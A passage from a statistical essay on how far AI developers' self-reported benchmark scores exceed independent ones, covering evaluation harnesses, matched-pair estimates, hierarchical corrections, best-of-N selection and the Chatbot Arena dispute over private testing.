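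The spread (τ) matters more than the mean (β) because a reader can subtract a known mean. Suppose a reader has only the self-report, and the true values are β = 5 and τ = 10. The correct estimate is then 65.4, with an SD of 7.1. Forgetting to subtract the 5 points would raise the estimate to 67.8, a small error relative to that SD. Subtracting the 5 points but assuming τ = 2 would give an estimate of 70.2, which is 4.8 points too high, with an SD of 2.7, less than half the correct one.

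A τ of 10 is appropriate when a reader knows only that a developer reported the score. Readers who also know the benchmark and the test set-up can often estimate the gap between the developer's score and an independent one more precisely, because much of the variation in that gap has identifiable causes.

### Where the gaps come from

In one well-known early case, the developer's score and the independent one differed for several reasons. In December 2024, OpenAI said that its model o3 could solve more than 25% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, published its own test in April 2025 and reported a lower score (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). Dataconomy (2025) put it at around 10%.

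OpenAI got its figure using what its research chief had called "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning far more computation per problem. The public version of o3 was also a different model, tuned for chat and other products. OpenAI also published a lower-bound score that matched Epoch AI's 10%. The bias was thus about 15 points for the headline score and close to zero for the lower bound. The case is now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-6 Astra scores 97.6% on the benchmark's hardest tier.

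The harness is often the largest cause of these differences on agentic benchmarks, where a model uses tools to work through a task in many steps. The changes of up to 11% and 15% that Epoch AI measured on SWE-bench Verified are both larger than the 6-point gap in the running example.

It can be hard for outsiders to tell when scores come from different model versions or levels of reasoning effort. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, used archived copies of OpenAI's launch page to track changes over about a day. On an internal version of the hacking test ExploitBench, the score for the older GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI later said that the higher figure reflected a reasoning level customers couldn't buy. The FrontierMath score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI told Forlini that the exact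 model version, harness and run add noise of "a few percentage points" to most evaluations, but both of these scores changed by more than that.

Hardware affects the score when a model writes and runs programs. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Gian Segato describes running the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings with the same Claude model and harness. The model scored 6 points higher with no limits than with the recommended limits strictly enforced. Increasing resources to three times the recommended level mainly reduced crashes and barely changed the score. Beyond that, the model could use methods that needed more memory, which made the test easier. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, five times the baseline added only 1.5 points.

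Scores can also differ because of how the evaluator connects to the model. Outside evaluators usually send questions through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. Many companies offer APIs for models with downloadable weights, and their quality varies. When Epoch AI ran the same open models through different providers, some returned error messages or empty answers, and some cut answers off below the advertised length. When Epoch AI requested three different reasoning levels for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS through an intermediary, Amazon's service ran the model at the same level each time. Such problems were worse for newer models, which evaluators want to test quickly, than for established ones. The choice of interface can affect scores even when the provider works properly. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service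 tasks, between its own API format and the standard one.

All these causes contribute to the bias b, while luck in a single run adds to ω and σ. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that a model's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was used.

### Independent tests often read low

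Many of these faults can only lower a score, because a failed request, a truncated answer or a program that runs out of memory loses points the model might have earned. Developers can dedicate hardware to their tests and know which settings suit their models, while outsiders often have to find those settings by trial and error.

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a Chinese model with downloadable weights. CAISI notes that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompt, harness and limit on how much text a model can process. In mathematics, CAISI used a prompt from the developer, Z.ai, that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Without that prompt, the scores were 5 to 10% lower. An evaluator who didn't have it would have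 recorded a gap of that size and might have blamed Z.ai for exaggerating.

Independent scores can also rise when the evaluator improves its methods. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and limits for SWE-bench Verified. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, this raised models' scores significantly. Comparing a developer's score with one of the older scores therefore exaggerates the developer's overstatement, because part of the gap comes from Epoch AI's earlier setup.

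A mean gap therefore measures the developer's bias minus the evaluator's. Suppose technical faults cost the evaluator in the running example, and others like it, an average of 2 points. The reader should then correct the test score from 70 to 72. If the reader took β = 5 from matched pairs with similar evaluators, β should fall to 3, which raises the corrected self-report from 71 to 73. The estimate of θ rises from 69.7 to 71.6, although the gap between the two published scores has not changed.

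Evaluators guard against such faults by first trying to reproduce a known result. CAISI matched Z.ai's published scores on GPQA Diamond and another benchmark to rule out errors in its set-up. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, did the same with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scores, using OpenAI's own coding harness. This is sensible, but it makes the matched pair less informative about bias. An evaluator who keeps adjusting a set-up until its score matches the developer's will find a small gap even if the developer's score is too high. Epoch AI describes trying to replicate known scores as a routine part of testing open models, which may be one reason gaps on GPQA Diamond are small.

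Matched pairs also miss any error that raises both scores. If a model saw the benchmark's questions during training, the developer and the evaluator will both get inflated results, and the gap between them may be zero. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified partly for this reason, calling it "increasingly contaminated" in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

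### Most scores have no matching test

Developers and independent testers rarely report scores for the same model on the same benchmark. Reuel and colleagues gathered about 102,000 published results, covering 49,865 combinations of a model and a benchmark. For 98.2% of these combinations, only one party had reported a score. Only 180, less than 0.4%, had scores from both a developer and an outsider. Even on MMLU-Pro, a popular test of general knowledge and reasoning, only 12 of 401 models had both.

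Reuel and colleagues found that when several organisations scored the same model on the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these disagreements did not involve a developer. For example, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, while the nonprofit Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two may have tested different models. The 5% threshold also does not account for sampling error, which can exceed 5% on a small benchmark.

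Developers' own reports seldom include independent evaluations. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined a random sample of 40 technical reports on models with downloadable weights and found that only 8 included any evaluation by a third party. Language models classified the reports, and no human has checked the classifications. The sample also leaves out models without a linked paper, which are the least documented. But outsiders may test a model after its report appears, and famous models get many such tests. Of the 213 results that Reuel and colleagues found for GPT-5, 186 came from outside OpenAI.

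Agentic benchmarks have the largest share of combinations with only a developer's score, at 15.1%, compared with 0.8% for safety benchmarks. The harness, hardware and interface can also change scores most on agentic benchmarks, so GPQA Diamond gives a poor estimate of the bias in developers' scores on them.

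## How can the bias be estimated across many models and benchmarks?

Most developers have only a few matched pairs, and often none on the benchmark a reader cares about. A hierarchical model combines a developer's own pairs with the average bias over all developers, giving more weight to the developer's pairs as their number grows. Using only the developer's few pairs would give a noisy estimate, while using only the average would ignore the evidence from those pairs.

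### A developer with two matched pairs

The model splits the bias in a developer's report into four parts:

b = β + u + v + w.

Here β is the average bias over all developers and benchmarks, u is the developer's deviation from that average, v is the benchmark's deviation, and w is the remaining bias specific to one model on one benchmark, such as the effect of a harness the developer used for a single release. u, v and w each come from their own normal distribution with mean zero. The statistical model is hierarchical because it estimates the individual biases and the spread of these distributions together.

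In the running example, the bias has a standard deviation of τ = 4, so its variance is 16. Suppose 9 of this variance comes from differences between developers, 4 from differences between benchmarks and 3 from everything else. Suppose also that this developer has two earlier matched pairs, on two other benchmarks, with gaps of 10 and 14 points. The test sizes are the same as before, so random error in the two scores adds a variance of 9 + 4 = 13 to each gap.

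Each gap therefore scatters around the developer's own average bias with a variance of 4 + 3 + 13 = 20, and the mean of the two gaps, 12 points, has a variance of 10. Weighting by precision gives the developer's departure from the average:

u = 9 / (9 + 10) × (12 − 5) = 3.3.

The expected bias is 8.3 points, about halfway between the developer's own record and the general average. Statisticians call this pull towards the average shrinkage. It makes sense because a mean gap of 12 from only two pairs probably owes something to luck. With more pairs the pull weakens:

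| Earlier pairs, mean gap 12 | Weight on the developer's own record | Expected bias of its next report | SD of that bias | Worth of the report in independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5.0 | 4.0 | 105 |
| 2 | 47% | 8.3 | 3.4 | 133 |
| 20 | 90% | 11.3 | 2.8 | 176 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 12.0 | 2.6 | 191 |

With two earlier pairs, the estimate of θ in the running example falls from 69.7 to 68.7. Without the independent test, it falls further, from 69.2 to 66.6.

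These weights depend on how much developers' biases differ, which is hard to estimate from only a few developers. If the biases of eight developers have a standard deviation of 3 points, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 2.0 to 6.1 points. The proper weight on two matched pairs could then be anywhere from 29% to 79%. A full Bayesian fit also puts a prior on this standard deviation and averages over its plausible values.

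### The average bias and the next report's bias

Donahue's 95% interval of 3.5 to 6.6 points is for the mean gap over many reports, not for the bias in the next report. Individual biases in those data have a standard deviation of about 10 points, so the likely range for a single new report is roughly −15 to +25. Collecting more pairs narrows the interval for the mean but barely changes the range for a single new report.

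Even the average bias, β, can be estimated only so precisely if the pairs all come from the same few developers. With eight developers, 15 benchmarks and the variances assumed above, the standard error of β cannot fall below √(9/8 + 4/15) = 1.2 points, however many pairs there are. The bias for a new developer on a new benchmark then has a standard deviation of √(16 + 1.4) = 4.2 points.

Subtracting the same average from every developer's score also does not change a ranking. Suppose two developers report scores of 76% and 74% for their models on the same benchmark. The benchmark's part of the bias cancels out of the comparison, but the rest does not, so the difference in true capability has a standard deviation of √(2 × (9 + 3 + 4)) = 5.7 points. Based on the two reports alone, the chance that the first model is more capable is only 64%. If both models came from the same developer, the developer's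 part of the bias would also cancel and the chance would be 70%.

### Applying an old correction to a new model

The calculation so far assumes that a developer's bias carries over fully from its earlier models. If the old and new biases have a correlation of 0.5, the two pairs add 1.7 points to the average instead of 3.3, and the expected bias is 6.7 points instead of 8.3.

Reusing a correction can do real damage, as Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found in a related problem. Many evaluators use a language model to mark other models' answers right or wrong. They estimate the judge's error rates from a sample that people have also marked, and correct the results. If the judge accepts a share q₁ of right answers and rejects a share q₀ of wrong ones, the overall share it accepts is

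(1 − q₀) + (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ.

This is linear in θ, like the earlier model in which the bias depended on capability, and its slope κ is q₀ + q₁ − 1. The correction divides by that slope, so with a slope of 0.1, any error in the intercept causes an error ten times as large in the estimate of θ.

Fiedler tested two models on questions from MMLU-Pro. On biology, one judge had a slope of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3. When slopes differ like this, using one set of error rates for both models can reverse a comparison, and in Fiedler's case study it produced a confident result with the wrong sign. In a simulation with slopes of 0.3 and 0.6, the shared correction was worse than no correction.

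Developers' scores probably follow true capability much more closely than these judges' verdicts do, so the amplification should be far milder. But Fiedler recommends estimating the bias separately for several models and sharing the correction only if the estimates are similar, and that check applies equally well here. It requires independent tests of more than one model, so reusing a correction saves less testing.

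### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A model can also provide evidence about bias if its developer and outsiders tested it on different benchmarks, as long as the benchmarks can be linked, for which item response theory provides a method. The best-known application of this theory to AI models is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which grew out of work by Ho and colleagues. They used least squares, which finds a single best value for each quantity. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index now comes from a Bayesian fit, which gives a probability distribution for each quantity.

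The expected score p follows the item response formula introduced earlier, where θ is a model's general capability, d is the difficulty of a whole benchmark and a is its slope. Two of the benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21, respectively. As capability increases from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI's steeper slope makes it much better at separating models near that difficulty, but it also saturates sooner.

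Actual scores vary around p following a beta distribution. This distribution covers only values between 0 and 1, so it avoids the problem a normal distribution has near 100%. Each benchmark has its own noise level ν, which is the standard deviation of its scores at p = 50%. At other values of p, the standard deviation is 2ν√(p(1 − p)). The prior for a typical benchmark centres on ν = 0.1, which gives a standard deviation of 10 percentage points at p = 50% and 4.4 points at p = 95%.

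A test with only 25 questions would have that much sampling error. Most benchmarks have many more questions, so noise of this size would come mainly from a mix of models' particular strengths, differences in set-up, and reporting bias that the index doesn't separate.

The scores alone cannot determine the scale, just as a single self-report cannot separate capability from bias. The predictions stay the same if we add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve every slope. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Other models get an average and a 90% interval relative to those two. In Epoch AI's data on the frontier trend, OpenAI's o3 has an index of 147.1, with an interval from 145.3 to 148.5.

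The data cover 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself and takes results for 32 from outside leaderboards. For the remaining 14, mostly older tests such as MMLU and GSM8K, it uses scores that developers reported. The fit includes only models with at least four scores. When a model has several scores on a benchmark, from different levels of reasoning effort or different providers, the index uses the highest.

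The published formula has no term for who reported a score. If every developer overstated its score on one of the 14 developer-reported benchmarks, such as MMLU, by the same amount in log-odds, the benchmark's estimated difficulty would fall slightly and the capability estimates would stay the same. The capability estimates become biased when some developers overstate more than others, or when one benchmark mixes developers' scores with independent ones.

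### Adding a term for the developer's bias

To allow for this, the index could include a bias B that applies only to developers' own scores:

log-odds of the expected score = a(θ + rB − d).

Here r is 1 if the developer ran the test and 0 if an outsider did. B is the sum β + u + v, now in index points, while w becomes part of the noise. In the running example, an overstatement from 70% to 75% is a shift of 0.25 in log-odds. That shift equals 1.2 index points on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI and 3.1 on one as shallow as WeirdML, so the same overstatement in log-odds distorts the capability estimate more on a shallower benchmark.

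If a developer's models have no independent tests, their scores depend only on the sum of capability and bias, θ + B. Raising the capability of all its models by 3 index points and lowering its bias by 3 would leave every predicted score unchanged. Because the index uses flat priors for capability, no amount of such data would move the estimate of u, the developer's own part of the bias, away from its prior. The uncertainty about u therefore carries over in full to the capability estimate of each model.

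For instance, o3's interval is 3.2 index points wide, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1. Suppose another model has an equally narrow interval, but all its scores come from its developer. If u has a standard deviation of 2 index points, including that uncertainty widens the interval to 7.3 points. More self-reports would not narrow it much.

The bias term could also go outside the bracket, as a constant shift in log-odds. A change in capability could then no longer exactly offset a change in bias, because raising θ has a larger effect on steep benchmarks than on shallow ones. A fitting program would therefore return an estimate of the bias even without any independent tests. But that estimate would depend entirely on the assumption that the bias is the same in log-odds everywhere, which few readers would have good grounds to make.

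An independent test of even one of the developer's models helps distinguish the developer's bias from the model's capability. It also helps with the developer's other models, to the extent that the bias carries over to them. The independent test can use a different benchmark from the developer's, as long as enough other models have been tested on both. This is especially useful when fewer than 1% of the combinations of model and benchmark have both a self-reported and an independent score.

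A single capability number can't capture the Claude models' relative strength in coding and weakness with images. If Anthropic had published only coding scores and outsiders had tested only images, the new term would have treated this specialisation as overstatement, a problem that exact matched pairs don't have. Evidence from two different benchmarks should therefore count for less than a matched pair, unless the statistical model includes several dimensions of capability, which take more data to estimate.

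Fits of this kind can also go wrong when there are few models or the models fall into clusters. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, compared four ways of fitting item response models in 18,000 simulated conditions. The classical methods could become too slow for large benchmarks, and the faster methods could rank models unreliably when the set of models was small or unevenly distributed. Their simulations use answers to individual questions, while the index treats each benchmark as one item, so the results are only a general warning for the index.

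### Recording who ran each test

Estimating a bias term requires data that keep both the self-reported and the independent score and label each correctly. Keeping only the highest score for each model and benchmark discards one score from any matched pair. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026), which compiles public scores for 84 models and 133 benchmarks, also keeps only one score when sources disagree. The order of preference is the developer's release blog, the system card, the technical report, the model's Hugging Face page, and then outside leaderboards.

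This rule suits their purpose, which is to predict a model's missing scores from the ones it has. When they hide known scores, their method recovers them with a median error of 4.6 points. They acknowledge that developers' scores may be too high, and that the method predicts the scores that would be publicly reported rather than the results of a controlled test. If a developer overstates all its scores by a similar amount, the predictions for its missing scores will also be too high, and checking them against the developer's other published scores won't reveal the problem. The collection records the web address of each score's source, and about half of the scores come from outside the model's developer, so a reader could restore the label.

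Each score needs a label for who ran the test as well as who published the result. Türkoğlu found that 22 of 40 technical reports copied some or all of their scores for competing models from other reports, while only 8 reran all the competing models under one set-up. A score for company A's model in company B's launch table may therefore look like an outside test when it is A's own figure. If B did run the test, it had a commercial reason to be less careful with A's model than with its own, so rivals' tests may need a separate bias term.

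*Evaluation Cards*, a project by Reuel and colleagues, has a field that records the evaluator's relationship to the developer as first-party, third-party or collaborative, taken from Every Eval Ever, a shared format for evaluation results. The field would give r directly, and the model could treat collaborative tests as a middle category and estimate their bias separately.

Leaving out developers' scores is simpler, but its effect is hard to judge from the resulting estimates. Donahue (2026), in *About This Project*, compares three estimates of how far the best Chinese models are behind the best American ones. Donahue's item response model, fitted only to third-party scores, gives a gap of 1.4%, the ECI gives 3 to 5%, and the index from Artificial Analysis gives 6.8%. The choice of benchmarks and the way each index weights them are more likely reasons for the smallest figure than the removal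 of inflated self-reports, which is Donahue's explanation. Artificial Analysis also runs its own tests, yet it gets the largest gap. Donahue's pairs also show no clear difference in bias between American and Chinese developers, and removing an equal bias from both sides would not shrink the gap.

### A simulation in which the answer is known

Testing directly whether a bias term brings a model's estimates closer to true capability requires a simulation with known true values, because nobody observes true capability in real data. Ahmad (2026), in *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Capability Tracking*, simulated 48 software organisations over 104 weeks and repeated this ten times. Each organisation had three capabilities that drifted over time. Two streams of automatic measurements of these capabilities were unbiased apart from gaps in the data. A staff survey every four weeks rated the capabilities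 too high, by an amount that was constant for each organisation and averaged 0.50 across them (standard deviation 0.25).

The survey corresponds to a developer's self-report, and the automatic measurements correspond to independent tests. Ahmad's method is a Kalman filter, which updates a normal distribution with each new measurement. The filter estimates the offset and capability together.

| Method | Typical error | Share of 90% intervals containing the true value |
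|---|---|---|
| Survey treated as unbiased | 0.218 | 63.1% |
| Tuned moving average | 0.145 | 90.0% |
| Filter without the survey | 0.141 | 89.8% |
| Filter that also estimates the survey's offset | 0.126 | 90.3% |

Treating the survey as unbiased was much worse than ignoring it, but estimating its offset made it useful. The filter initially assumed an average offset of zero, and the data corrected this error.

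The simulation is weak evidence of how well the method would work on AI developers' scores. Its automatic measurements are unbiased by construction, and Ahmad notes that without them the filter could not separate the offset from capability. The filter was also given the size of the measurement errors from separate calibration data. Each organisation had about two dozen surveys with the same offset, whereas an AI developer may have one or two matched pairs for a model and then change its harness for the next one. So little data would barely correct a wrong prior. Even in the simulation, the filter's 90% intervals contained the true value only 82.9% of the time when the measurement noise rose by 80% partway through and the filter was not given the new noise level.

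Ahmad also gave the two automatic streams correlated errors, with a correlation of 0.65. A version of the filter that treated these errors as independent produced intervals that were too narrow, and only 86.2% of them contained the true value.

### Errors that both scores share

Matched pairs, as noted earlier, miss any error that the developer and the evaluator have in common. Call this shared error c:

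y = θ + c + error

s = θ + b + c + error.

Subtracting one score from the other removes c along with θ, however large c is. SPAR lists training on benchmark data among the things its matched pairs can't detect.

Suppose the reader in the running example suspects such an error, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. The two scores together still measure θ + c well. The precisions of the test and the corrected self-report add up to 1/9 + 1/20 = 0.161, which is a variance of 6.2, and their weighted average is 70.3. As a measurement of θ alone, though, that average has a variance of 6.2 + 25 = 31.2. Combining it with the prior gives

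posterior SD = 1 / √(1/100 + 1/31.2) = 4.9.

The standard deviation has doubled from 2.4, and the estimate falls from 69.7 to 67.9 because the prior now has more weight. If the reader expects the questions to have leaked, c should also have a positive mean. An expected inflation of 3 points would lower the estimate to 65.6.

| Evidence, with a shared error of SD 5 | Posterior SD |
|---|---|
| Independent test only | 5.0 |
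| Test and self-report | 4.9 |
| Both, plus another independent test on the same questions | 4.7 |
| Both, plus unlimited tests on the same questions | 4.5 |
| Both, plus a test with 20 new questions | 4.4 |
| Both, plus a test with 230 new questions | 2.6 |

Repeating the flawed test cannot bring the variance of the evidence below 25. Twenty new questions of the same kind and difficulty, which the model can't have seen, help more than any number of repeats. They also give information about c, because the same evaluator can compare the model's results on the old and new questions.

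Shared errors can lower scores as well. Epoch AI found that 43% of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath's three lower tiers had errors, as did 40% of those in the top tier. The ECI now rescales those scores so that the highest achievable score counts as 100%. On the lower tiers, a score of 40% becomes 40/57, or 70%. If a developer and an outside evaluator had both used the original answers to score such a model, they would have agreed closely on 40%, and both would have been about 30 points too low.

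The grader is another possible source of bias. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews 90 studies of AI systems that improve themselves and distinguishes two ways in which a final test can be independent. The first is that its tasks played no part in choosing what to keep during development, which was true in 60% of the studies. The second is that its grader does not share the systematic errors of the grader used during development. An outside evaluator with new questions could still fail the second condition by using the same language model as a judge that the developer used. For example, if that judge favours long answers and the developer has trained its model to give them, both the developer's score and the evaluator's will be too high.

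Ho and colleagues looked for such inflation in the data behind the original index. They compared two sets of capability estimates, one from nine benchmarks on which at least one of eight leading developers had published a score, and one from ten on which none had. All 19 benchmarks dated from 2024 or later. If developers had trained for the benchmarks on which they publish scores, models should look more capable on the first set. Models did look more capable there, but only by 0.12 units, or about two and a half months of progress at the rate the paper estimates. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences as large, with an average p-value of 0.22.

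This is mild evidence against large differences in inflation between models. It is much less informative about inflation that all models share, because an equal boost for every model makes a benchmark look easier without changing any model's estimated capability. Detecting shared inflation requires questions that no model has seen.

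## What happens when the developer reports the best of several results?

The calculations so far assume that the random error in a developer's report averages zero. That assumption fails if the developer runs a benchmark several times and publishes the highest score, since the highest score usually comes from a lucky run. Picking it turns random error into upward bias and also makes the published score less variable.

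If N independent runs of the same model each score θ plus a normal error with standard deviation λ, the highest score is below a value x only when all N scores are. Each score is below x with probability F(x), so the highest is below x with probability F(x)ᴺ. A single unbiased run has a 1 in 2 chance of scoring below θ, so the best of ten runs has a 1 in 1,024 chance.

| Runs, N | Average excess over θ, in units of λ | SD of the highest score, in units of λ | Excess if λ = 4 points | SD if λ = 4 points |
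|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.67 | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.59 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.43 | 10.0 | 1.7 |

The highest of ten scores varies less than a single score because it is low only if every run goes badly, and very high scores are rare even in ten runs. The inflated score therefore also looks more repeatable. If a customer asked the developer to repeat all ten runs, the new maximum would probably be similar, which would wrongly reassure the customer.

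### The running example with ten runs

Suppose the developer's 76% is the best of ten runs with a spread of λ = 4 points, and that nothing else biases it. The likelihood of a reported maximum follows from differentiating F(x)ᴺ:

p(s | θ, N) = (N/λ) φ(z) Φ(z)ᴺ⁻¹, with z = (s − θ)/λ.

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of z. For s to be the best result, one of the N runs has to score exactly s and the other N − 1 have to score less.

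Multiplying this likelihood by the prior and the likelihood of the independent test gives an estimate for θ of 69.7, with an SD of 1.8. The constant-bias formula gives almost the same estimate, 69.6, with an expected bias of 6.2 points and a total SD of 2.3. Also including the 3-point harness bias from the earlier breakdown (SD 3.2) would lower the estimate to 68.4 and raise its SD to 2.3.

A reader who considered only the small spread of the published maxima and treated 76% as an unbiased score with an SD of 2.3 would get an estimate of 73.3, again with an SD of 1.8. The selection would have moved the estimate by more than 3 points without making it look any less certain.

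If the reader knows N and λ, though, the best of ten runs is more informative than one ordinary run. Its variance is about a third of a single run's, so it provides as much information as 2.9 ordinary runs. The average of all ten would provide as much as ten, and the reader would not need to correct it for selection.

### When nobody outside knows N

Developers seldom disclose how many runs they made. The reader can put a prior on N and average the likelihood over it:

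p(s | θ) = Σ P(N) p(s | θ, N).

Suppose the reader gives equal probability to 1, 10 and 100 runs. Before seeing any scores, the reader should expect inflation of 5.4 points with a total SD of 5.0, close to the original example's 5 and 4.5.

| Number of runs | Estimate with the independent test | Estimate without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.5, SD 2.3 | 73.8, SD 3.7 |
| 10 | 69.7, SD 1.8 | 69.3, SD 2.3 |
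| 100 | 66.8, SD 1.3 | 65.8, SD 1.7 |
| Unknown, equal chances of 1, 10 and 100 | 68.9, SD 2.4 | 68.4, SD 3.8 |

The independent test also provides some evidence about N. A 6-point gap between the two scores is about what ten runs would produce, so the probability of ten runs rises from 33% to 49% and the probability of a single run falls to 15%.

The inflation grows more slowly as N increases. Going from one run to ten adds 6.2 points, going from ten to 100 adds 3.9, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds 2.9. A reader who knows only that the developer made hundreds of runs can therefore estimate the inflation quite well. The estimate is more uncertain when the reader doesn't know whether there was one run or ten.

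The spread λ matters more as N grows, because the inflation is λ times a factor that increases with N. If the reader's value for λ is off by one point, the correction is off by 1.5 points for ten runs and 2.5 points for 100. If the reader's uncertainty about λ has an SD of one point, the corrected report has an SD of 2.9 points after ten runs and 3.1 after 100. Then 100 runs no longer give a more precise estimate than ten, so the small SDs in the table for 100 runs apply only if the reader knows λ well.

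Correlation between the runs reduces the inflation. Suppose half the variance comes from something that affects all ten runs equally, such as an unusually easy set of questions. That half moves every score together, so it doesn't affect which is highest. The inflation is then 6.2 × √0.5 = 4.4 points, as if the developer had picked from four or five independent runs. But picking the highest score doesn't reduce the shared half of the variance, so the SD of the reported score rises from 2.3 to 3.3 points.

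### Lucky runs and better checkpoints

Developers also choose among checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model from different stages or variants of its training. Some checkpoints are better than others, so part of the top-scoring checkpoint's lead may be real.

Suppose the 4-point spread now describes ten different checkpoints, each tested once. With 525 questions, sampling error accounts for 4 of the total variance of 16, and real differences between checkpoints account for the other 12. On average, the winner's 6.2-point lead divides in the same proportion, with 4.6 points from real differences and 1.5 from luck. How much of the lead counts as bias depends on which model the developer releases.

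| What the developer does | Expected overstatement | SD |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best of ten runs of one model | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Picks the best of ten checkpoints and releases it | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Picks the best of ten checkpoints but releases an eleventh | 6.2 | 4.2 |

In the second case, the combined estimate for the released model is about 73%, compared with about 70% in the other two cases. The developer has used the benchmark to find a better model, which is an ordinary part of development. The developer could remove the remaining luck by running the winner once more and publishing that score instead.

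Reasoning effort can work in the same way. OpenAI publishes the highest score across effort levels. A customer who can select the highest-scoring level gets whatever real advantage it has, but someone who uses the default setting may not.

Even a real lead on one benchmark may not carry over to other work. Choosing the highest-scoring checkpoint favours those that are unusually good at the benchmark's style of question, which also biases the score as a measure of general capability.

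### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented dispute over this kind of selection concerns Chatbot Arena, where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. LMArena, which runs the site, converts the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model. In this model, the log-odds of winning depend on the difference between the two models' strengths. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the votes, ignoring ties. LMArena's scores would normally count as independent tests because it does not work for the developers, but developers could test unreleased models under code names and then choose which to make public.

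*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) measured how common this was by collecting 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asking the anonymous models who had trained them. It found 27 private models from Meta on the main leaderboard, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon, but none from academic labs. Meta's total was 43 with the separate image leaderboard included. These are minimum figures, since some models did not reveal their maker. They also aren't the N for any particular published score, because a company may test models for several products at once.

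Singh and colleagues estimated the benefit by simulating variants whose true scores followed a normal distribution around 1,200 and recording the highest score. Their summary of findings reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while an appendix gives 50 points from 20. Both figures depend on the assumed spread between variants. Based on the expected maximum of a normal sample, the first implies a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27.

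LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* made this objection, calling the variance arbitrary. LMArena calculated that testing 50 models with 3,000 votes each gives a boost of around 11 points, which fades as new votes arrive. It also argued that any larger gain has to come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good.

The two sides were largely measuring different things. In their appendix, Singh and colleagues estimate that a score has a random error of 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. For 50 identical models, they calculate an inflation of 17.7 points, using the approximation √(2 ln N), which is too high when N is 50. The exact multiplier of 2.25 gives 14.3 points, not far from LMArena's 11. If the models also differ in true strength with an SD of 20 points, the winner's expected lead rises to 47 points, of which 43 are a real advantage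 with Arena voters and 4 are luck.

LMArena is therefore right that luck explains little of a large gain, provided that the developer releases the winning model. But selection can still distort the ranking of companies, as Singh and colleagues argue. A company that tests 50 variants can overtake one that submits only one, even if the second company's models are better on average. LMArena replied that a policy it published in March 2024 lets any developer submit as many variants as the developer's capacity allows.

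#### Two experiments on the live leaderboard

Several of the researchers behind the paper work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. They submitted two copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling LMArena that the models were identical. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Publishing only the higher score would have put the model's reported score 8.5 points above the average of the two.

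LMArena replied that the scores had overlapping confidence intervals, giving them as 1,069 ± 27 and 1,054 with a margin of about 20. The difference is well within chance, which is consistent with the experiment's point that chance alone can produce a higher score for a developer to choose. But a single pair of scores is weak evidence of how large the average gain is.

The second experiment used two versions of Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better than the other on different internal benchmarks. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. If these scores were about as noisy as those of the identical copies, the 38-point gap is a little over two standard errors, so part of it is probably real. It's hard to tell how much without repeat tests of each version.

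#### What fresh votes can fix

Singh and colleagues recommended that LMArena publish every private result permanently and limit each developer to, for example, three variants at a time. Full publication would let readers know N and estimate the spread.

LMArena promised a smaller change. If a developer tests more than ten models in parallel, LMArena will mark the winner's score "provisional" until it has 2,000 fresh votes after release. Fresh votes are unbiased because they play no part in choosing the winner, but pooling them with the old votes only shrinks the excess due to luck. With 2,000 votes from before the choice and 2,000 from after, half of that excess remains. Using only the fresh votes would remove it at once but make the score noisier. Neither method would help if the developer released a different model from the one tested.

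### The Llama 4 Maverick case

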